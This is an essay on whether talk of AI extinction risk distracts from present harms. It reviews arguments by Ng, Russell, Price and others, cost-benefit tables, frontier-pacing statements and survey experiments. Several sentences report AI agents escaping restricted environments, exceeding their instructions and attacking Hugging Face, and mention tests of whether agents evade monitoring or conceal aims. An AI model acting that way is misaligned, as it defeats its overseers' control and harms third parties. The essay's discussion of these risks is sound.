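In 2015, when he was developing AI for the Chinese search company Baidu, Andrew Ng compared the danger of evil AI to overpopulation on Mars. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he imagined people dying of pollution in a Martian colony hundreds of years from now. That might be a pressing problem by then, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He allowed that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but saw no path to that from the software he was building. Translation programs had already processed more English and Chinese than anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated far worse than people, which suggested to him that human-level AI would need very different algorithms. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reported his complaint that hype about evil AI was whitewashing the more serious problem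 of job displacement.

Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo helped to organise four workshops on AI for the White House in 2016, where speakers presented the early detection of skin cancer as a promising use. That October, they argued in *Nature* that fears about AI's future were distracting researchers from systems already used in hospitals and courtrooms, and that there was no agreed way to measure those systems' lasting effects on people.

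Crawford and Calo gave the example of a program that predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It worked well in most cases but advised doctors to send people with asthma home, although asthma puts them at high risk. The program had learned from records of people needing further care, where asthma patients rarely appeared because the hospital automatically sent them to intensive care. Understanding this mistake required knowing how the hospital treated asthma, so Crawford and Calo wanted lawyers, sociologists and others to study each system together with its surroundings. With driverless cars, for instance, they wanted people to ask how safe a car should be before it goes on the road, and whether the money would do more good in public transport.

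In 2023, after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price wrote a reply, and his *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes the editorial's main charges. The editors compared talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention away from the real issues. They also thought that portraying AI as an all-powerful machine helped technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the arguments for regulation.

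Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender argued in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* (2023) that present harms should come first. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of their wages. They also described the often traumatic work of contractors who label disturbing material so that chatbots won't reproduce it. In their view, AI's potential to wipe out humanity was imaginary, and companies were using pseudoscientific reports about it to misdirect regulators.

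These writers agree about where attention should go, but for different reasons. Ng's argument depends on the danger being too far off to work on. Crawford and Calo could accept that the danger is real and still object to how much of the public debate it occupies. Hanna and Bender deny that it is real, partly because they think language models cannot reason.

### Is the danger too remote, or is it too early to work on?

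In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Stuart Russell replied to Ng's claim that the danger was too far off. He argued that the time needed to prepare matters as well as the date of arrival. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act, because the time needed to develop a defence could not be known in advance. But the asteroid, like the aliens in the 2014 article, is certain to arrive, so the comparison assumes that the danger from AI is certain too, which Ng doubted.

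Russell's version of the Mars comparison is better than Ng's. Ng's version makes the danger seem fanciful because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, but companies are spending huge sums to build more capable AI. Russell thought a fairer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. His version also shows that, unlike with an asteroid, people are causing the danger themselves and could change the plan.

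In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (MIT Technology Review, 2016), Allan Dafoe and Russell answered Oren Etzioni, who treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. They objected that the same reasoning would justify ignoring climate change. They also recalled that in September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine", less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard invented the nuclear chain reaction. This is one well-chosen example, and Herbert Simon's 1960 forecast was wrong in the opposite direction, expecting progress too soon. Both errors are reasons not to rely much on a predicted date.

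Ng's timescale now looks far too confident. If even the slowest trend in OpenAI's research tasks continues, AI would be able to complete month-long projects by about 2041. That projection is uncertain, but it is hard to see how anyone could now be sure that the danger is centuries away. Ng also described the danger as software becoming evil or sentient, but a system can pursue the wrong aim without being either.

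*Nature*'s editors were not alone in questioning the urgency. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and asks whether the signatories of the 2023 Statement believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If they did, it says, the industry leaders among them should have shut down their data centres at once. The challenge to company executives is fair, because their conduct is some evidence of what they believe. But a danger can be urgent even if the next few systems are harmless, if preparing for it takes a long time. Competition could also explain the executives' conduct, since a company that stops alone leaves the field to its rivals.

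Ng's second claim, that early work can't be productive, is harder to answer, because a long lead time is no reason to start if nobody knows what to do. But the claim was stronger when he made it than it is today. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) gave many examples of research they considered worthwhile, but a list of topics doesn't show that the research will succeed, and in 2015 researchers had no AI agents capable of long and varied tasks on which to test a safeguard. Researchers now have such agents, and when OpenAI set its own to break out of their restricted environments, the agents found flaws that its engineers could fix. Nobody could have run that exercise on the software Ng was describing.

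In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) gave a more hopeful reason for not slowing down. He accepted that people could probably do little to stop a superintelligence that had decided to exterminate them. But delay makes sense only if progress in AI is likely to produce such a system, and he thought Bostrom's thought experiments gave no support for that. He compared controlling AI to making longer-lasting batteries for electric cars. Nobody in 2016 knew exactly how to do it, but everyone knew roughly where the solution would come from. Bringing a live tyrannosaurus back from the Cretaceous, by contrast, is a problem nobody has reason to expect to solve. If progress in AI will show us how to control it, delaying that progress also delays the solution.

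Agar expected machines to become capable of acting in the world only gradually, which would give people time to correct them. IBM's Watson could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city, but it couldn't plan a trip there. The events of 2026 partly support his view, because AI agents did improve gradually and OpenAI was able to stop the ones that exceeded their instructions. However, the battery comparison overlooks how much harder it is to measure whether a capable system will keep obeying people when it no longer has to. Anyone can measure how far a car goes on one charge, and buyers will pay for a longer range. Companies could therefore make rapid progress on what they can measure and little on control.

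### Is attention a fixed quantity?

People who put present uses and harms first often argue that research funding and attention are limited, so the money and time that go to one problem are not available for another. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, cite the computer scientist Mark Riedl, who argued that a focus on existential threats implies that other harms are not happening or don't matter.

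In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), the mathematician Olle Häggström questions whether the study of AI's present harms and the study of its existential risk compete for a fixed amount of attention. If they do, one can gain only at the other's expense. But more attention to one field may make people take the whole subject more seriously, and some of the new interest may spill over to the other.

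Suppose newspapers publish 100 articles a month about AI's dangers, 80 on present harms and 20 on extinction, and the number on extinction then doubles to 40. If the total stays at 100, articles on present harms fall to 60. If readers' interest pushes the total up to 130, they rise to 90. Häggström cites two preliminary studies in which attention to existential risk seemed to help concern about present harms, and other researchers have since studied the question in larger experiments.

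The claim that attention to AI is scarce is partly true, and more so for expert time than for newspaper coverage. Public interest may grow, but a doctoral student who spends four years on deceptive AI can't spend the same years on classifiers for skin lesions, and a legislature that passes one AI law may not return to the subject for a long time.

Häggström also looked for cases of people worried about extinction telling those who work on present harms to keep quiet, and found few. He acknowledges that his sympathies lie mainly with research on existential risk, so he may judge his own side leniently. But he points out that the argument over scarcity depends on whether the risk is real. If existential risk from AI is only a ghost story, as the AI critic Meredith Whittaker called it, any money spent on it is wasted, even if money is plentiful. If the risk is real, it is no objection by itself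 that work on it takes resources from something else, because every worthwhile project does that.

### Does the talk serve AI companies?

The suspicion is reasonable, because a chief executive who warns that the company's products may soon outwit humanity is also telling investors how powerful those products are. Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher, called the 2023 Statement "openly regulatory interference". According to Sætra and Danaher, the reasoning behind such charges is that companies that want to avoid regulation must appear responsible, and public concern about extinction may help them do so without changing much. Hanna and Bender dismissed as toothless the voluntary promises that companies made to President Biden in the summer of 2023.

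A speaker's motives affect how much we should trust him, but they don't change the probability of what he describes. We can discount an executive's warning and still listen to academics who have no product to sell. We should discount reassurances in the same way. Ng was building AI for Baidu when he said the danger was centuries away, and a company that sells AI benefits if the public believes that too. We can better judge whether a proposed rule is a way of avoiding regulation by checking whom it binds and what happens if they break it than by guessing at its supporters' motives.

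### How improbable must a disaster be before we can ignore it?

Price thinks the *Nature* editorial overlooked a basic principle of risk management: the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before people can reasonably ignore it. He proposes the slogan "big bang, low bar".

The principle comes from the fact that some mistakes do more harm than others. An emergency department sends many healthy people for heart tests because missing a heart attack is much worse than an unnecessary test. A criminal court requires strong proof, and so lets some guilty people go free, to avoid convicting the innocent. Both set their standard of proof according to which mistake would do more harm. Price argues that if wrongly dismissing a danger could lead to extinction, those who dismiss it need much stronger evidence than those who only ask others to take it seriously.

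His historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers at the company that supplied its booster seals had warned that the seals might fail in freezing weather, and the day before the launch they argued for hours against it. NASA officials were scornful, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management had been aiming for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers, they put the risk at about one in 100.

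For AI, Price takes a much stricter standard from commercial aviation. Airlines make about 100,000 flights a day, so around three serious accidents a year would be roughly one for every 10 million flights. He suggests this as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could destroy the species. With about 8 billion people alive, a one in 10 million chance of extinction amounts to 800 expected deaths, so the limit is less extreme than it may sound. However, Price doesn't say what corresponds to a flight, and one in 10 million for each new model is a looser limit than one in 10 million for the whole century.

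An obvious worry is that the principle permits too much. If tiny probabilities count, anyone can stop any project by imagining a big enough disaster. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In one version, a mugger threatens to use magic to torture an enormous number of people unless you hand over your wallet. You hardly believe him, but he can always name a number so large that the expected harm outweighs the loss of your wallet.

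Price has two answers. The first is that people have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the concern, and a mugger has none. The second is that the probabilities experts give for AI risk are far from tiny. Dafoe and Russell provide some support for this in MIT Technology Review, citing Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. But the question combined merely bad outcomes with existential catastrophe, so the figure for catastrophe alone must be lower.

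The second answer only partly saves the principle, because it works for someone who thinks the probability is 5 percent but not for someone who has considered the arguments and settled on one in a million. That estimate is still above Price's aviation limit, and the person who holds it must decide how far to trust multiplication when the probability is little more than a guess.

Even if we accept the principle, it settles only whether the danger deserves attention, not how much a government should spend or on which measures. A large danger doesn't justify a programme that would do nothing to reduce it. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent and thinks a research programme would remove a thousandth of the danger. Another puts it at 0.1 percent but thinks the programme would remove a tenth. Both expect the programme to reduce the chance of extinction by one in 10,000,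 so they should value it equally, although the first person's estimate of the danger is a hundred times higher. Price takes no side on how dangerous AI is, and he recommends managing present and future risks together because resources are finite.

### What would delay cost?

Etzioni complained that predictions of doom ignore AI's potential to prevent medical errors and car accidents. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said more bluntly that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis. Russell replied that nobody calls nuclear safety engineers opponents of electricity, and that AI's benefits depend on safety. In the two decades after 1990, the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the rate just before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Russell blames accidents for the slowdown, although cost probably contributed too.

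His reply addresses people who object to any mention of risk, but it leaves out the harm done by delaying a useful technology. That harm can be large, and deaths caused by delay matter as much as deaths caused by faulty technology. About 33,000 people died on American roads in 2013. If driverless cars could halve that number, each year of delay would mean about 16,000 more deaths, and six years would mean roughly 100,000. This is only an illustration, because Waymo's record does not yet show how much its cars reduce deaths, and no company could replace every human driver at once.

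Now suppose that a safety measure would reduce the risk of extinction but would cost 100,000 lives through delayed benefits. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, it breaks even when:

reduction in the chance of extinction = 100,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 80,000

This reduction is very small, which is why the stakes dominate many arguments about existential risk. Whether the measure can achieve it depends on how large the danger was initially.

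| Chance of extinction without the measure | Share of that danger the measure must remove |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 8,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 800 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 80 |
| 1 in 80,000 | all of it |
| 1 in 10 million | no share is enough |

A danger of one in 10 million reaches Price's limit, but eliminating it would save only 800 expected lives. It might therefore justify some research but not a measure that causes 100,000 deaths. Agar's conclusion, that fear of a very improbable outcome shouldn't delay AI's benefits, is right for anyone whose estimate is near the bottom of the table. For anyone near the top, even a rather ineffective measure would be justified despite those deaths.

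The calculation can mislead because the lives lost through delay are fairly easy to estimate, but the reduction in risk is usually a guess. If the measure has only a one in ten chance of working, it must cut the risk by one in 8,000 when it does. The measure could also increase the risk, for example by holding back careful developers while reckless ones carry on.

People also disagree about whom to count. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, explains that valuing every life equally arguably means counting people not yet born, who could vastly outnumber everyone alive today. Counting them makes the break-even reduction much smaller than one in 80,000. Baum notes the irony that the same principle of equality leads some people to fight racial bias in the courts and others to treat that bias as minor compared with humanity's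 future.

A count of lives lost also leaves out whose lives they are. Bristow and colleagues suggest that people who work on present harms tend to prioritize those who already bear the heaviest burdens, while people who work on existential risk tend to want the greatest benefit for the greatest number. Two people could therefore agree on every probability in the table and still disagree about which should come first.

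### Would limits on frontier models delay cars or scanners?

The break-even example assumes that making AI safer means delaying driverless cars or medical tools. The best-known recent safety proposals would not directly delay either.

On 22 October 2025 a group of scientists and public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence. According to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and President Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that organised the Statement on Superintelligence, published the full text in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* and later listed more than 71,000 signatures. The ban would stay in force until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus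 that developers could proceed safely and controllably. The signatories are asking governments to forbid something that leading AI companies say they want to build, which doesn't fit the theory that such warnings are advertising.

The statement's preamble, reproduced in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, distinguishes AI tools, which "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity", from systems that would significantly outperform everyone at essentially every cognitive task. Waymo's driving software and the skin cancer tool DERM are plainly tools in this sense, so a ban that followed the statement's wording would not apply to either.

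Some of the 2026 proposals were milder still. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Willison (2026) quotes their central request, for an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief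 scientist.

Building such tools would delay almost nothing, because the letter's signatories aren't asking anyone to slow down yet. The tools would let a government that wanted a slowdown arrange one in months, say, instead of years. The signatories' concern is also narrow. Willison describes it as intense competition combined with AI that speeds up its own development, which doesn't include driving skills such as recognising traffic cones.

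Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Critics who think such talk serves companies could reasonably point out that leading firms might welcome rules that slow their rivals. But no company can solve the problem alone. The Axios headline compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. A company that wants everyone to slow down may therefore keep racing until it can verify that its competitors have stopped.

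Some limits could still affect medicine. To prevent superintelligence, a regulator must stop developers before they reach it, by limiting something measurable such as the computing power used in training. If the limit is too low, it might block a general-purpose model that would have helped to design drugs. Developers can also adapt general-purpose models to read medical scans, though they could keep adapting existing models during a pause. Of the three applications, news writing would be affected most directly, because chatbots that give voters the wrong deadline would improve more slowly.

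The best argument from benefits therefore concerns what future general-purpose systems might do, and has little to do with driverless taxis or today's scanners. "Pacing the Frontier" itself begins by saying that AI could help create a dramatically better future. If a slowdown delayed cures so much that 10 million people died, the break-even reduction in extinction risk would rise from one in 80,000 to one in 800. Someone who puts the danger at 10 percent might still think a slowdown would reduce it by that much. The signatories of the 2025 statement would add that most of the benefits could come from tools, without superintelligence, but nobody yet knows whether they are right.

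### Working on both

Several writers have looked for ways to reduce the conflict where present and future concerns compete. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, call the division into two camps a mistake. They argue that people worried about the long term should take an interest in today's policies and research, because these could shape what is possible later, and that people worried about the present could use the other camp's forecasts and contingency plans. Accident reporting is a plausible example. A regulator that has learned to collect crash reports from driverless cars, along with the mileage figures needed to interpret them, is better prepared to collect comparable data on AI agents.

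Baum would divide the field differently, into researchers who pursue AI for its intellectual interest and those who want it to benefit society. Both sides of the old dispute belong to the second group, and he suggests that they recruit more researchers, study how to make any kind of AI more beneficial, and press for policies that cover all of it. He says they should often emphasise near-term AI, because researchers and politicians are more interested in it. This is sensible for measures that help with both present harms and the long-run danger, but it would do little for research on problems that only very capable systems have, such as concealing an aim until it is safe to act on it.

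In *Bridging the gap*, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas propose that the two sides seek an "incompletely theorized agreement", a legal idea in which people support the same policy for different reasons. Sætra and Danaher mention algorithm audits and bans on military uses of AI as areas where this might work. Audits are a good candidate because people checking whether DERM misses cancers on dark skin and people checking whether OpenAI's agents can evade monitoring both need a right to inspect a company's data and publish what they find. At present they mostly depend on the company's goodwill, as the insurance institute did for Waymo's mileage and METR did for Anthropic's data.

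Sætra and Danaher recommend ordinary risk management. They place each risk on a grid according to its likelihood and impact. In their tentative version, extinction caused by runaway AI has a low likelihood and a very high impact, while bias is almost certain but has a smaller overall impact. An organisation can then tolerate a risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. They compare this with a chemical company where one executive worries about spills, another worries about whether a business that emits so much carbon has a future, and a competent board would deal with both.

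The grid makes it easier to see what people disagree about, but it doesn't determine where to put extinction, or how many cases of discrimination should count as much as a small change in the probability of extinction. Some critics would refuse to fill it in. Bender, for example, has said that people concerned about existential risk are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms. Sætra and Danaher accept that the grid is unlikely to settle the matter for anyone who sees the choice of risks as a political act.

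Others question whether the two kinds of risk are separate. In response to the 2023 Statement, Calo said that if AI threatens humanity, it does so by worsening inequality, the quality of information and the exploitation of natural resources. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has developed this idea into an account of existential risk in which many smaller harms accumulate, gradually weakening a society's institutions until it can no longer recover from a shock it would once have survived. This differs from the usual account, in which one superhuman system causes a sudden catastrophe.

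If Kasirzadeh is right, some work on present harms is also work on existential risk. But the account needs evidence that particular harms build up and are hard to reverse; otherwise almost any harm would count. False news stories and wrong answers to voters' questions might qualify if they steadily made people less able to agree on facts or hold a government to account. A driverless car that enters a closed lane probably wouldn't, even if it endangers people working there, because engineers can correct the fault before it does wider damage.

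Even a funder who accepts all these proposals must decide what to pay for next. More pictures of skin cancer on dark skin would very likely help, since Daneshjou's team closed the performance gap between light and dark skin by training on such images. Tests for concealed aims might find nothing or might detect a danger to everyone, and nobody can say how likely either result is. A funder has good reason to pay for the pictures if they put the worst-off first or think the existential danger is below one in a million, and for the tests if they put the danger at several percent and think the tests have even a small chance of working.

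## How does what people are shown about AI change how worried they are?

What people read about AI changes how worried they are, though usually not by much. In experiments with 10,800 people, headlines about extinction made readers somewhat more likely to think AI could cause a catastrophe, and did not reliably make them less concerned about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. There is much less evidence about the effect of good news, such as a safe driverless taxi or a program that finds cancers. In autumn 2026, about a third of Americans chose the most worried answers when pollsters asked whether AI might end humanity, but the polls don't show whether that year's incidents had frightened them.

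### An experiment with headlines

The distraction hypothesis is the claim that talk of existential risk reduces concern about AI's immediate harms. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) found a version of it in interviews with 25 scholars in the summer of 2020. The scholars thought that the most common stories about AI, both frightening and rosy, distracted the public from what the technology could currently do. The study did not test whether the stories had this effect on the public.

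Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this question in three online experiments in February, May and June 2024, with 9,300 American and 1,500 British participants. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

Hoes and Gilardi compared four groups of participants. Three groups each read five headlines with a few opening lines, about either AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its beneficial capabilities. The control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that only the content would differ between the groups that read them.

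Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The experiments used three scales:

- capability, how likely AI is to cause an outcome or be capable of causing it;
- likelihood, how likely the outcome is within the next ten years;
- impact, how significant the outcome would be if it happened.

Study 1 used only the capability scale, which doesn't separate what AI could do from what it will do. Hoes and Gilardi therefore added the likelihood and impact scales in Study 2, and used all three in Study 3. The table gives the main effects of reading the existential headlines, with P values in brackets, adjusted for the number of tests. A P value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines had no effect.

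| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks, 1 to 5 | +0.28 (under 0.01) | | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (under 0.01) | | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate risks, 1 to 10 | | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate risks, 1 to 10 | | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The existential headlines modestly raised ratings of existential risk in both studies that used the five-point scale. A rise of 0.28 points is 7 percent of that scale's range. Study 3 used a ten-point scale for the same question. The rise there was 0.31 points, and after adjustment it could easily have been due to chance.

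The best evidence for the distraction hypothesis is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2, where people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter less if they happened. The P value was below 0.01 before adjustment. But Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual threshold of 5 percent, three or four of 69 tests would look significant even if no headline had any effect. Adjusting for the number of tests raised the P value to 0.051, just above the threshold.

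A p-value of 0.051 does not prove that nothing happened, since the 5 percent threshold is only a convention. Study 3 gives a better reason to doubt the fall, because it repeated the question with more people and found a small change in the other direction. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points, less than 2 percent of the scale. The article's title therefore slightly overstates the result. In their discussion, Hoes and Gilardi claim only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. Hoes likewise says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

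In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and thought AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because existential harms could include human extinction. The scale may be partly responsible, since someone who rates mass unemployment a nine can rate extinction only one point higher.

None of the three scales measures whether people think action is needed now. The likelihood scale combines probability with time until arrival, and the impact scale is a rough measure of stakes, but no question covered how long safeguards would take to build. A reader could therefore become more afraid of extinction and still think there is plenty of time.

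Seeing five headlines in one online survey is also very different from following years of news coverage. The control group read nothing, so some of the effects may come from reading anything at all about AI. And people's survey answers about their worries are weak evidence of how a government divides its budget or a parliament its time. Voters might remain just as concerned about biased software while their representatives spent their time on extinction risk.

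The group that read about AI's beneficial capabilities is the most relevant to whether present successes make the long-run danger seem more pressing. Hoes and Gilardi report estimates for the existential headlines but not for how the positive ones changed fear of extinction, although they have published the data needed to calculate this. Even that figure would be hard to interpret, because a reader might be alarmed that AI can do so much or reassured that it does so much good. A more useful experiment would give one group a story about Waymo's low injury rate, another a story about its cars entering closed lanes, and a third a story about one language model doing many unrelated jobs. It would then ask everyone how likely and how near they thought a dangerous system was.

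### An hour at Harvard

Some people's views can shift more after an hour of argument than after seeing five headlines. In March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard arguing that advanced AI could cause extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

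Survey participants estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The mean answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The mean is a better guide than the median, which rose from 50 to 70 percent, because people chose from seven ranges and the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. Most participants, 54 of the 89, did not change their answer.

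Estimates changed most among people who had heard only a little about the subject. Of these 15 people, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, and the average rise was 12 percentage points. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The groups had started with similar estimates, so the difference appeared during the event. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have got more out of the counterarguments, but two people changing their minds is very little evidence.

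This audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and 93 percent already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 Statement before Soares spoke. About 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same wording in a 2024 survey. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers answering a similar question about extinction or disempowerment gave a median probability of 5 percent, a tenth of this audience's estimate before the talk.

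The survey also had no control group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even anonymously. The speaker was one of the two people who wrote up the results. The survey did not ask about present harms, so it can't show whether the newcomers' new fear displaced any other fear.

Other research suggests that subject and tone matter. *Paper Summary*, which describes an earlier study of American and Dutch audiences, reports that mass media items raised awareness of existential risk from AI, especially among women and people with a bachelor's degree, but did not increase support for military involvement in AI development. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, a frightening article raised the perceived risk most, while a hopeful one did more to increase support for regulation, partly because it made readers think regulation would work.

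A campaigner might also avoid the subject of extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group. But a campaign about jobs might increase support for regulating AI in general without increasing support for research into systems that conceal their aims.

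### Did talk of extinction crowd out present harms in 2023?

Institutions could be distracted even if individuals are not, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI systems as human-like. It says Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple version of the hypothesis about individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

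Public interest in extinction from AI rose sharply in spring 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent researchers began to issue warnings. That rise allows a partial test of the distraction hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true of institutions, then governments and funders should have neglected present harms afterwards.

Policymakers and funders mostly continued to address AI's present harms in 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement as well as more extreme dangers. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference. In August the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's organisation $1.33 million for three years, nearly four times as much per year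 as a grant it had made in 2021. In November ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

The British government's AI Safety Summit that November is better evidence for the hypothesis. Three of its four round tables on risk concerned subjects related to existential danger, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers replied that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with present harms. This division of work is reasonable, provided those bodies do their part.

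None of this shows what would have happened without the talk of extinction. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022 and increased interest in all areas of AI, so funding for work on present harms might have risen even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so some of the 2023 grants may have been decided before the warnings.

The argument that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms rests partly on the claim that such talk produces hype and investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the investment made people worry about extinction. The paper accepts that executives who resist regulation and recommend self-regulation could distract from present harms, but asks whether talk of extinction made those executives prominent.

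Arvind Narayanan once accepted the distraction argument but has since said he was wrong. He thinks that even when campaigners for AI safety and AI ethics were unwilling to work together, they often benefited from each other's efforts, as they did with the 2023 order. His concession carries some weight because he is a leading sceptic of superintelligence.

### Availability, distance and a finite pool of worry

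Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms that might explain how news about AI affects people's fears. The best known is availability, the tendency to judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In 1973 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appeared more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, but 105 people chose the first for most of them. Words that begin with K are easier to think of than words with K as the third letter.

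The availability heuristic predicts that a person who often sees driverless taxis will easily believe that AI is capable and can take a driver's job. Nobody can remember human extinction, so examples of it have to come from fiction. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose comments fit this well. He could picture self-driving trucks running day and night along the interstate, and he worried mainly about his job. When he turned to the possibility of machines killing everyone, he mentioned *The Terminator*.

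The example of one truck driver illustrates availability but doesn't test it. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines also made existential risk easier to imagine, and people's ratings of it rose. But readers might have treated the headlines as new information, which would make it reasonable to revise their estimates. To isolate availability, researchers would have to make examples easier to recall without telling people anything new, for instance by showing them a scene from a film they already know.

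Psychological distance is how remote something feels because it is far off in time or space, happens to other people, or may never happen. In an experiment published in 2002, Nira Liberman, Michael Sagristano and Yaacov Trope asked people to imagine events such as a camping trip and sort the things they might need into groups. People who imagined the trip in the distant future used fewer, broader groups than those who imagined it happening soon, which suggests that distance makes people think in more general terms.

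Extinction from AI is distant in several of these ways. It lies in the future, it may never happen, and most people have no personal experience to connect it with. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* lists this lack of personal connection as a barrier to engagement, along with reluctance to think about death and difficulty grasping exponential growth. This distance could explain the poor results for extinction messages, but the results would fit equally well if people had considered the danger and decided it was improbable.

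Riding in a driverless taxi might make AI feel closer without making extinction feel any closer. A passenger who takes one to work may start to think of AI as something that drives people to work, and that could make the long-run danger feel even more remote. Nobody seems to have tested this.

The finite pool of worry is the idea that people can worry only so much, so concern about one danger reduces concern about others. This would explain the distraction hypothesis. In 2004, James Hansen, Sabine Marx and Elke Weber reported that as farmers in Argentina grew more concerned about politics, they became less concerned about the climate, although the climate had become no safer.

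The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a harder test of whether new worries displace old ones, because it gave almost everyone something new to worry about. Darrick Evensen and colleagues compared surveys of people in Britain from April 2019 and June 2020 and found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen. Hoes and Gilardi's results are similar. In their Study 1, reading about extinction made people think AI was also more capable of causing immediate harms, which is the kind of spillover Häggström thought possible.

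The distraction hypothesis is more plausible as a claim about what experts and legislators work on than about what people worry about, because people can worry about several things at once but experts and legislators have limited time.

### Will any achievement settle the matter?

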